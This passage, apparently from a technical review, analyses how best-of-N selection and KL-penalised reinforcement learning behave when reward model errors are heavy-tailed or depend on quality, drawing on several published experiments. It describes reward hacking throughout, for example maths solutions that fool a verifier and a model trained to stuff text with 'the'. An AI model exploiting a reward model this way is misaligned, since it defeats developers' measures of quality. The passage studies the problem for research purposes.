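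The benchmark in this example would still rank reward models correctly, because the wider range of quality raises every model's accuracy. The ranking becomes unreliable when the size of a reward model's errors on the test pairs poorly predicts their size on the candidates.

Wen and colleagues' experiments fit this distinction. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, treated each in turn as the gold standard, and compared the others' accuracy with their best-of-N results. With RewardBench's original pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75. It was no higher, at 0.64, when the test answers came from the same language model as the best-of-N candidates. The choice of prompts mattered more. Results on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other category.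 All ten reward models started from the same language model, so their errors may have been more alike than those of models developed independently.

### What a fall in true quality reveals

If true quality falls as N grows, at least one premise is false. Gao and colleagues infer this from their curves, where the gold score rises and then falls, and they expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause.

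Dropping the premise about quality or the one about test pairs leaves the benefit of more selection intact, so if more selection makes results worse, the premise about errors must have failed. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N on grade-school maths problems peaked at 79.3% correct and dropped to 71.5% at N = 512. Answers were either right or wrong, so quality was not normally distributed, but the percentage correct would still not have fallen if the errors had been normal with equal spread. The reward model's errors must have had a different shape, or a spread that depended on whether the answer was right.

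A curve that keeps rising is much weaker evidence that the premises hold, because quality also kept rising in the six simulations where the spread of errors was far from equal and was largest for the best answers.

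## How errors at the top of the score range decide the outcome

An answer that scores far above the rest may be excellent, or it may be an ordinary answer that the reward model has greatly overrated. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. Pairwise accuracy contains very little information about this, because very large errors affect only a tiny share of answer pairs.

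### Two explanations for a high score

Suppose right answers have quality 1, wrong answers have quality 0, and half of all answers are right. The score is quality plus an error drawn from the same distribution for both kinds of answer. An answer that scores 5 is then either right with an error of 4 or wrong with an error of 5. The odds that it is right equal the frequency of errors of size 4 divided by the frequency of errors of size 5.

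If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of size x has a frequency proportional to exp(−x²/2). For a score of 5, the odds favor an error of 4 over an error of 5 by exp(4.5), or about 90 to 1. For a score of 10, they favor an error of 9 over an error of 10 by more than 13,000 to 1. The odds grow with the score because each additional point of error reduces the frequency by a larger factor than the one before.

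At the standard scale, Laplace errors become rarer by a factor of e, or about 2.7, with each point further from zero in either direction. The odds that a high-scoring answer is right are therefore about 2.7 to 1, whether it scores 2 or 200.

Student-t errors also have a bell-shaped distribution, but large errors become rarer only as a power of their size. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, and with very many the distribution is almost normal. With three degrees of freedom, errors of 4 are 2.2 times as common as errors of 5, but errors of 99 are only 1.04 times as common as errors of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality.

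The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is right.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

### Light, exponential and heavy tails

Gui and colleagues prove that these three patterns are general, assuming that quality lies within fixed limits and that the error is independent of quality. The outcome depends on how fast the logarithm of the error's frequency falls as the error grows.

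- **The price rises without limit**, as with normal errors. The expected quality of the top-scoring answers approaches the best possible.
- **The price settles at a constant λ**, as with Laplace errors. Among the top-scoring answers, each quality level r appears in proportion to its original share times exp(λr). Best-of-N levels off above the average but below the best.
- **The price falls to zero**, as with Student-t, log-normal and power-law errors. These are the heavy-tailed errors. The expected quality of the top-scoring answers returns to the average of random answers.

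The height of the plateau depends on the size of the errors and how hard the prompt is. Halving the scale of the Laplace errors in the example raises the plateau from 73% to 88%. If the language model gets only 10% of its answers right, the plateau at the original scale is 23%.

The examples of the three classes have pairwise accuracies within two percentage points of each other, but their success rates at N = 256 differ by up to 31 points. With normal errors of equal spread, accuracy is 0.729 and best-of-256 picks a right answer about 93% of the time, as calculated earlier. In the Laplace example, accuracy is 0.724, but success reaches 73% by about N = 16 and stays there. In the Student-t example, accuracy is 0.713, and success peaks at about 73% at N = 11, then drops to 62% at N = 256 and 54% at N = 10,000.

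Gui and colleagues also show exactly when a higher score can mean lower expected quality. Suppose each added unit of error makes an error less likely by some factor. If that factor never shrinks as errors grow, expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. If the factor shrinks anywhere, then for some mixture of two quality levels, expected quality falls as the score rises over part of the range.

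A reward model belongs to the heavy-tailed class even if only a small fraction of its errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in 100,000 has an error drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the rest have normal errors. Nearly all the most extreme scores then belong to those rare answers, and as N grows, the quality of the selected answer eventually returns to the average. As with the rare flaws discussed earlier, the effect is negligible at N = 256, because fewer than 0.3% of candidate sets contain such an answer.

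The assumption most likely to fail is that a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality. The model is a neural network that computes its score from the answer, so whatever makes an answer good or bad can also affect the size of the error. For example, the model may make a different kind of error on a confident but false answer than on a hesitant but correct one.

### The best N with Student-t errors

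With heavy-tailed errors, best-of-N has a finite best N whenever some amount of selection beats random choice. For Student-t errors, Gui and colleagues give a rough formula for it. If ν is the number of degrees of freedom and σ the scale of the errors, the price of an error of size x is

(ν + 1)x / (νσ² + x²)

This rises until x reaches σ√ν and then falls, so a higher score is stronger evidence of quality up to roughly that point and weaker evidence as it climbs further. Best-of-N should therefore work best when the winner's error is typically about σ√ν, which happens when N is about one divided by the share of errors larger than σ√ν. With one degree of freedom, a quarter of errors are larger, so the predicted best N is 4.

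| Degrees of freedom | Rough formula | Exact best N, half of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 26 | 22–24 |

The best N is the same at error scales of 1 and 3. With three degrees of freedom, tripling the scale lowers pairwise accuracy from 71% to 58%, but the best N stays at 11. Larger errors reduce how much selection helps but hardly change the N at which it stops helping. This applies when errors are large compared with the range of quality. When errors are small, the best N is higher, because heavy-tailed errors then dominate only at more extreme scores.

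These numbers are much smaller than the hundreds of candidates that developers sometimes use. But we can apply them to a particular reward model only if we know its errors follow a Student-t distribution with that many degrees of freedom.

### When wrong answers get more erratic scores

As described earlier, if the spread of normal errors depends on quality, selection converges on the level with the widest errors. The reason lies in the logarithm of the normal density. For an answer of quality r whose errors have standard deviation σ(r), the log-density at score s is, apart from terms that matter less at high scores,

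−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s × r/σ(r)²

The s² term depends only on the spread of the errors. Quality enters only in the second term, which grows linearly with s. At high enough scores the s² term is larger, so the answers with the widest errors win even if they are the worst. When all answers have the same spread, the s² term is the same for all of them, and the second term favours the best.

An extreme score is evidence that an answer is of the kind whose scoring errors have the heaviest tail. If the tails have the same shape for every kind of answer, it is evidence that the answer is of the kind whose errors have the widest spread. It is evidence of quality only if the spreads are also equal. A spread that grows towards both ends of the quality range need not do any harm, because if the best and worst answers tie for the widest errors, the difference in quality favours the best.

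Yano and colleagues reach the same conclusion for right and wrong answers without separating scores into quality and error. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest score among the right answers and the highest score among the wrong ones. If the scores are normal, the highest of n draws is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 log n). When right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, the highest wrong score starts behind and climbs faster. Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover:

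n* = exp((difference of means)² / (2 × (difference of spreads)²))

For means 1 apart and spreads of 1.0 and 1.3, as in model B from the swapped-spread example, n* is about 259.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a scale rather than the exact best N, although it came close to the best N in their simulations. For model B, n* is 259, but success peaks at around N = 15 and has dropped to 64% by N = 256. It falls to 50%, no better than a single random answer, at around N = 3,000. One reason for the gap between n* and the best N is that √(2 log n) greatly overstates the highest of n normal draws at these sizes.

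The formula is also extremely sensitive to the spreads. The table keeps the means 1 apart and the spread of right answers at 1.0.

| Spread of wrong answers | Pairwise accuracy | Crossover n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.739 | about 268,000 |
| 1.3 | 0.729 | about 259 |
| 1.5 | 0.710 | about 7 |

With a three-point change in accuracy, the crossover moves from 7 candidates to more than a quarter of a million. A developer who estimated the spreads from a few dozen labelled answers could easily be wrong by 0.1, so the estimated crossover might be off by a factor of a thousand.

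Pairwise accuracy determines whether best-of-2 beats a single answer, while the tails of the score distributions determine whether success approaches 100% or zero as N grows. Yano and colleagues point out that all four combinations are possible. For example, a reward model can rank most pairs wrongly, which makes best-of-2 worse than a single answer, and still approach perfect selection at large N.

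Even when an imperfect reward model's failure rate approaches zero as N grows, it falls much more slowly than a perfect selector's. A perfect selector's failure rate shrinks exponentially with N, while an imperfect model's shrinks only as a power of N when scores are normally distributed and right answers have the wider spread. For model A, the failure rate is roughly N to the power −0.69, apart from factors that change more slowly.

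This analysis could fail on real scores in at least two ways. It assumes that scores follow a normal distribution up to the highest values, where there are few answers to check this against. It also uses the overall spread of scores to estimate the upper tail. If wrong answers vary more only because some of them score extremely low, the larger spread does not hurt best-of-N. This may happen in practice, since many of the score distributions that Yano and colleagues measured have a longer tail at the bottom than at the top.

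### Simulations of 162 settings

To test how much of this theory holds at practical values of N, Gui and colleagues simulated 162 settings with N up to 512. They combined three distributions of quality, six correlations between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95, and nine kinds of error. The errors were normal, Laplace, Student-t with six different degrees of freedom, or proportional to the answer's quality. Each setting used 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a downturn only if the fall from the peak to N = 512 was statistically clear.

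| Distribution of quality | Downturn | Highest at N = 512 | Flat or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between two limits | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Right or wrong | 28 | 7 | 19 |
| Normal | 17 | 31 | 6 |

When quality was uniformly distributed, the case closest to the theorem, all 24 downturns came from Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. These errors produced a downturn at every correlation. Normal and Laplace errors never produced one, and the Laplace curves flattened out in five of six settings.

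Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom are technically heavy-tailed, but quality was still highest at N = 512. The theory accounts for this, because the gain over random choice eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512, that factor is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom and 0.81 for 30. A tail only slightly heavier than normal would therefore reduce quality only at values of N that no developer is likely to use.

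Higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller, but did not remove it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, quality peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. The fall after the peak shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. If score and quality were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.95 would mean a pairwise accuracy of about 90%, so even a very accurate reward model could have passed its best N by 64 candidates. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, quality peaked at N = 128 and then fell by only 0.02, which a developer would probably not notice.

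The theorem doesn't cover normally distributed quality because that distribution has no upper limit. The top scores can then go to exceptionally good answers as well as to answers with exceptionally large scoring errors, which probably explains why this group had the fewest downturns.

The 12 simulations with unequal spreads, described earlier, were not among the 162. When the errors were widest for the worst answers, quality peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and then fell. The failing case with a rank accuracy of 0.828 was the one with a correlation of 0.8. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality showed no clear fall by N = 512, although the theory predicts one at larger N. As with heavy tails, accuracy mattered a good deal because it determined how many candidates the developer could use before further selection lowered quality.

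All these simulations confirm the mathematics when its assumptions hold. They can't show which kind of error real reward models make.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers usually try to limit the damage from reward model errors with a KL penalty. Training maximizes the average score minus a constant times the KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its answers are on average no better than the original model's.

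The proof constructs such a model by picking a very high score t and raising the total probability of all answers scoring above t to 1/t. Since each of those answers scores more than t, the average score rises by roughly 1 or more. The KL divergence is about 1/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those answers became more likely.

Suppose the original model scores above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and the new model raises that probability to 1/t. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the new model's KL divergence from the original is about 0.013 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the gain in average score is the same, but the divergence is about 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the original probability is exp(−t), the divergence is about 1 nat in both cases. Multiplying the raised probability by a constant multiplies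 the gain by the same constant, and with a heavy tail the divergence still goes to zero as t increases.

A KL divergence of 0.013 nats is less than a tenth of best-of-2's, yet the favoured answers have become a million times as likely. Best-of-N can't do this with few samples, because it makes no answer more than N times as likely. A small KL divergence therefore limits how much best-of-N can favour any answer, but it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning has found a handful of answers with enormous errors.

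Kwa and colleagues also analyse a procedure, much closer to best-of-N, that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the kept answers returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

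In simulations of best-of-N with up to 65,536 candidates, quality had twice the standard deviation of the error, except in one setting where the error had infinite variance. With normal errors, the selected answer's quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew. In five of six settings with log-normal or Student-t errors, it peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the range. With infinite-variance errors, it never rose clearly above the quality of a random answer.

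In a further experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on a score with an added error. The error was heavy-tailed and depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The average score eventually passed a billion, and the model produced text crammed with "the". A training algorithm can therefore find the kind of answer the theorem describes. However, the error was artificial, and they note that capping the scores would have prevented the result.

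Capping or squashing the scores does little for best-of-N, though it is a sensible remedy in reinforcement learning, where the size of a score affects the average. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, so squashing that preserves the order leaves the choice unchanged, and a hard cap only creates a tie among the answers that reach it.

### What two real reward models showed

Kwa and colleagues also measured the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could have indicated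 a heavy tail.

The paper also used a search algorithm that edits a text token by token to raise its score, because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes. The best text it found for Starling scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary output. Llama assigns that text a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats, and its average score would rise by roughly 0.02 points. Best-of-N would need more than a million samples to reach that KL divergence. The search did not find the enormous scores at low KL divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

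This is decent evidence against very heavy tails in those two models. It is weaker evidence that selection is safe, because the measurements are of scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed scores as a strong sign of light-tailed errors, which is reasonable if a score is simply quality plus error. But wrong answers can have all the top scores even when the score distribution looks normal. In model B, the combined distribution of scores for right and wrong answers is close to normal, and the success rate still falls.

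Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell under heavy selection. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, perhaps because people dislike the features that the reward model overrates. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

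Their example shows that dependence between error and quality can do harm even when the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. A score of 6 could come from an answer of quality 6, which almost never occurs, or from a mediocre answer with an error of 5 or more, which is far more common. Hard selection therefore converges on answers no more than one standard deviation above average, even when the candidates include exceptional ones.

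### Estimating the tail from the scores

If the right amount of selection depends on the tail, a developer might hope to measure the tail and adjust. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose doing this separately for each prompt, using only the scores of the sampled answers. They rescale scores to run from 0 to a maximum of 1 and model the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum as

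u^(1/κ)

The larger κ is, the more answers score near the maximum. The share scoring above 0.9 is one in ten billion at κ = 0.1, 10% at κ = 1, and 63% at κ = 5.

They call the crowded case heavy-tailed, meaning that many scores lie near a ceiling. Elsewhere in this literature, a heavy-tailed error is one that occasionally produces a score far above everything else. Bounded scores can't have that kind of tail, so the two theories neither confirm nor contradict each other.

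To estimate κ, they use the Hill estimator, a standard method for studying the tails of distributions. It uses each score's distance from the maximum possible score. It divides the distance of the (K+1)th highest score by the distance of each of the K scores above it, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. For example, if the maximum is 1 and the three highest scores are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the distances are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. With K = 2, the ratios are 5 and 2, so the estimate of κ is about 1.15. In their experiments K is the square root of N, so with 1,024 candidates the estimate uses the top 32 scores.

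The theory bounds how far a selection rule's results can fall short of the best possible. The bound loosens as the rule weights the candidates more unequally, because unequal weights can magnify the reward model's average error, and it tightens as the rule achieves higher scores. Hsu and colleagues compare two rules that pick an answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. One uses weights that grow exponentially with the score, and ordinary best-of-N is its extreme case. The other, which Huang and colleagues proposed, uses weights that grow linearly.

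When high scores are rare, exponential weights are better, because linear weights hardly favour the few candidates that stand out. When scores cluster near the maximum, there is little left to gain, and linear weights limit the damage from errors. *Best-of-Tails* therefore moves from exponential towards linear weights as the estimate of κ rises. The estimates varied widely across 500 test prompts, which is a reason not to use the same rule for every prompt.

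Hsu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, and it can go wrong when the scores form several clusters, as is to be expected when some answers are right and others wrong. The formula that turns κ into a choice of weights is a heuristic. The method also needs a known maximum score, but many reward models have no fixed upper limit on their scores.

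A more basic difficulty is that the theory describes the average size of the reward model's errors but not which answers have them. The same set of scores, with the same κ, could have right or wrong answers at the top. Yano and colleagues make a similar point about scores that are heavy-tailed in the usual sense, which do no harm if the right answers have the heavier tail. The shape of the scores can be a reason for caution, but finding out which answers are at the top requires labels. When labels are available, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. If errors are independent of quality, that curve bends steadily downwards for normal errors, becomes a straight line for exponential ones and flattens out for heavy-tailed ones.

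## What happens to true quality as the number of candidates grows

In theory, true quality can rise, level off or fall as N grows, depending on errors that barely affect pairwise accuracy. To find out which happens in practice, experimenters need to know the true quality of many answers. Some have used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, and others have chosen problems whose answers a program can check.

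### A law for best-of-N

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements, using the 6-billion-parameter gold reward model and the smaller proxies described at the start. They held out 10,000 of the labelled pairs for testing. For each proxy, they picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of N, took its gold score, and averaged the gold scores over prompts. As N grew, the average gold score first rose and then fell.

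If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a simple formula fits these curves well:

R = d × (α − β × d)

R is the average gold score of the selected answers minus that of unselected answers, in standard deviations. The constants α and β differ between proxies. If β were 0, the gold score would rise linearly with d, which is roughly what happens when errors are normally distributed. The larger β is, the more the curve bends down.

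The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at the maximum.) At d = α/β, R returns to zero, so the selected answers are no better than random ones.

For large N, the KL divergence is about log N − 1, so the best N is roughly exp(1 + α²/(4β²)). Because of the exponential, a small change in β causes a large change in the best N. The table shows R for α = 1 and three made-up values of β.

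| β | N = 2 | N = 16 | N = 148 | N = 1,000 | N = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

With β = 0.25 the best N is about 148, and with β = 0.20 it is about 1,400. The difference in true quality between these two proxies is 0.01 at N = 2 and 0.50 at N = 60,000. The curve is quite flat around its peak. With β = 0.25, 16 candidates already give 90% of the maximum, and 1,000 still give 95%.

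Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended best-of-N to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. Many formulas could have fitted the original data, so this advance prediction is much better evidence than the fit. But the formula can't hold for every N, because it predicts that scores eventually fall without limit, and the quality of real answers has a floor.

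The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked a sentence about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34, and it picked the same sentence with 1,000. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole with a gold score of 0.55. "True quality" in these experiments is itself the output of an imperfect network, which here scored the pothole above the sponge.

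### What changed the coefficients

Both coefficients changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β fell as proxies got larger, and a lower β by itself raises the peak and moves it to a larger N. Gao and colleagues interpret this as larger proxies being more robust. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, where the score stops tracking quality among unusual answers, and they see regressional Goodhart, the harmless kind, in the linear term. The proxy's own score rises roughly linearly with d, and the amount by which its slope exceeds α reflects selection for noise.

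More training data also gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, although the trends in α and β were less clean. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a substantially better one.

Using a larger language model to write the answers made little difference to overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because its answers were better to begin with. But for both models, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

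One result favours held-out measures. Gao and colleagues had guessed that two proxies with the same validation loss, which is the training loss averaged over held-out pairs, would perform equally well under selection, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They compared validation loss with the gold score at N = 1,000 across many combinations of parameter count and data size, and found what they call weak evidence for the guess. The experiment with repeated data also fits the guess. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655, so the loss improved noticeably only where the gold score did.

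This is evidence that an average over ordinary pairs can predict the result of very heavy selection, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. All the proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, and the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. The proxies' errors may well have differed mainly in size, in which case any good average measure would rank the proxies correctly. Validation loss also uses the size of the score differences, which accuracy ignores.

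*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) trained three kinds of reward model on the same 40,000 examples and used each as a proxy to select among up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model, based on Mistral 7B, supplied the gold scores. The answers selected by the standard Bradley-Terry model had the highest proxy scores of the three but the lowest gold scores. The gold ranking is more informative than the proxy ranking because scores from different reward models have no natural common scale.

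### Maths solutions that fool the verifier

The decline appeared in maths a year before the scaling law was published. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and used a verifier to choose among a language model's solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. They never compared answers in pairs, so the decline isn't limited to models trained on preferences.

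With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, the share of test problems solved rose up to about 400 candidates per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They used 100 candidates as their standard, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation. Verification helped enough that a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

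They got even better results by letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best with only the top 3 to 5 solutions out of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. It makes the outcome depend less on the single highest score, so one badly misjudged solution is less likely to decide the answer. But voting also uses information missing from the scores, which is how many solutions reach the same number, so its success doesn't prove that the top scores were misleading.

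### Reversing the ranking at the top or at the bottom

Neither of these experiments isolates the errors that caused the decline. One way to isolate them is to start from a perfect ranking and add errors in a chosen place, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did mathematically in *Chasing the Tail*. They assumed that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, reversed the order of either the best or the worst answers, and computed the outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which weights each answer by an exponential function of its score.

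When the reward model ranked the best answers in reverse order, the trained model's win rate against the original model looked acceptable at small KL divergence but fell sharply as the divergence grew. A reward model that ranked the top 10% of answers correctly and misgraded the rest led to nearly the best possible result at moderate divergence.

Putting the reversed rankings into the quality-by-rank formula gives the same comparison for best-of-N. Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the better half of the answers, and another reverses the worse half. Each misranks only the pairs with both answers in its reversed half. That is a quarter of all pairs, so both models have an accuracy of 75%.

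| N | Perfect ranking | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.504 | 0.996 |

The two models perform identically at N = 2. At N = 256, reversing the order of the worse half does no measurable harm, but reversing the order of the better half reduces the selected answers to average quality.

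If the reward model reverses the order of only the best tenth of answers, its accuracy is 99% and best-of-256 quality is 0.90. The loss is mild because every answer in that tenth has a quality of at least 0.90. Selection does serious damage only if mediocre or bad answers reach the top of the ranking.

These are calculations, and nobody has trained a reward model to have exactly such a flaw. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this with real models in an experiment on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. They refined the rubrics by asking a language model what distinguishes two answers to the same prompt, and then trained the language model Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting scores. On all four sets of test prompts, win rates were higher, by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points, when the two answers came from a very strong model than when they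 came from a weaker one. This is what we'd expect if telling excellent answers apart matters most. However, the stronger model's answers may also have led to better criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy on excellent answers.

### Averages that rise while some problems get worse

Experimenters can compute a best-of-N curve from one fixed pool of answers to each prompt. A pool of four answers has six possible pairs. The top-scoring answer wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one. Weighting the quality of each answer by its share of wins gives the exact average result of best-of-2 on that pool. The same counting works for every N up to the size of the pool, but not beyond it.

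Yano and colleagues scored the largest pools, which had 10,000 answers each. The problems cover school maths, competition maths, formal proofs and programming. All six reward models ranked near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

In 71% of cases, right answers had a higher mean score but a narrower spread than wrong answers. If the scores were exactly normally distributed, best-of-N would eventually fail in all of those cases as N grew.

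The table gives the percentage of correct selections for four of the reward models. The last three columns cover only the problems on which Yano and colleagues found reward hacking, their term for selection that helps at first but later favours wrong answers.

| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | Hacked, N = 32 | Hacked, N = 256 | Hacked, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
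| Skywork 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 25.9 | 17.9 |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 4.9 |
| Allen AI 8B | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

Across all problems, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates with every one of these models, but generating 256 times as many answers added only 3 to 6 points. On the hacked problems, accuracy collapsed. Since these are the problems where selection failed, the collapse is little evidence of how common such failures are. But it does show that average accuracy can rise even when extra candidates lower accuracy on many problems.

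One reason the average rose even though 71% of cases met the condition for failure is that the crossover can lie far beyond any practical N. For the Skywork 1.7B model on competition problems answered by Pythia 12B, a fairly weak language model, the reported means are 3.3 points apart and the spreads are nearly equal, about 3.1 and 3.3. The crossover formula then gives an N with dozens of digits.

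On the same problems answered by Llama 3 8B, the spreads are 1.9 and 2.8, and the formula gives a crossover of only about 70 candidates. The formula is only a rough guide because these figures summarize many problems, but a crossover that low would suggest widespread failure well before N = 8,192. That failure doesn't appear, probably because the scores aren't normally distributed and, as noted earlier, much of the wrong answers' extra spread lies at the bottom of the score range. In a formal test on the Pythia answers, a normal distribution acceptably fit the Skywork 1.7B model's scores for wrong answers on only 23% of problems.

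### Plateaus and downturns on maths problems

Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in a smaller set of pools with a stricter test. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, then scored all the answers with four open reward models. In the normal setup, where the reward models received both the question and the answer, their rank accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.81.

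Seven of the eight curves peaked before N = 256, including all four on GSM8K, which peaked between N = 12 and N = 24. But the largest fall from a peak to N = 256 was 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When a curve is flat, random error determines where its highest measured point falls, and choosing that point afterwards makes the drop that follows look real. The same effect inflates the score of the best-of-N winner.

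To allow for this, Gui and colleagues used a confidence interval wide enough to cover every point that might have come out highest. They counted a downturn only if the whole interval for the drop was above zero. With normal input, none of the eight curves had a downturn by this standard. The intervals are fairly wide, so some of the MATH-500 curves could still have a true fall of 2 or 3 points.

Accuracy clearly fell at larger N when the reward models were given only the answers. With the Tulu 3 8B reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6.0 points by N = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8). The model's top 1% of answers were 3.1 points less accurate than the average answer. When the same model was also given the questions, its top 1% were 5.4 points more accurate than average.

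The unfamiliar format may have caused much of the failure when the question was removed, because the answer also moved to the place where the user's message normally goes. When Gui and colleagues kept the conversation format but replaced the question with the words "Question omitted", the curve peaked at N = 96 and did not clearly fall afterwards. There was no clear fall with a question from a different problem either. In the failing condition, the top-scoring answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to have a marked final answer, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the failure.

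### Failures in code

Gui and colleagues ran the broadest check for failures at the top of the ranking, covering 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 combinations. The tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following precise instructions, and writing short Python programs. The answers came from PPE, a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four answers the reward model scored highest with that of all 32.

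In 59 combinations the top four were at least as good as the average. The six exceptions were all in programming:

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Best N | Fall by N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 0.537 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.514 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.452 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 0.387 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 0.477 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.464 | 1 | 4.5 |

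Only Eurus 7B met the strict definition of a downturn, with a clear fall after an earlier peak. Skywork Llama 8B had a similar shape, but its fall was not statistically clear. The other four reward models gave the best results with no selection at all. They were also the only ones with a rank accuracy below 0.5, where the best-of-2 formula predicts that adding even a second candidate makes results worse.

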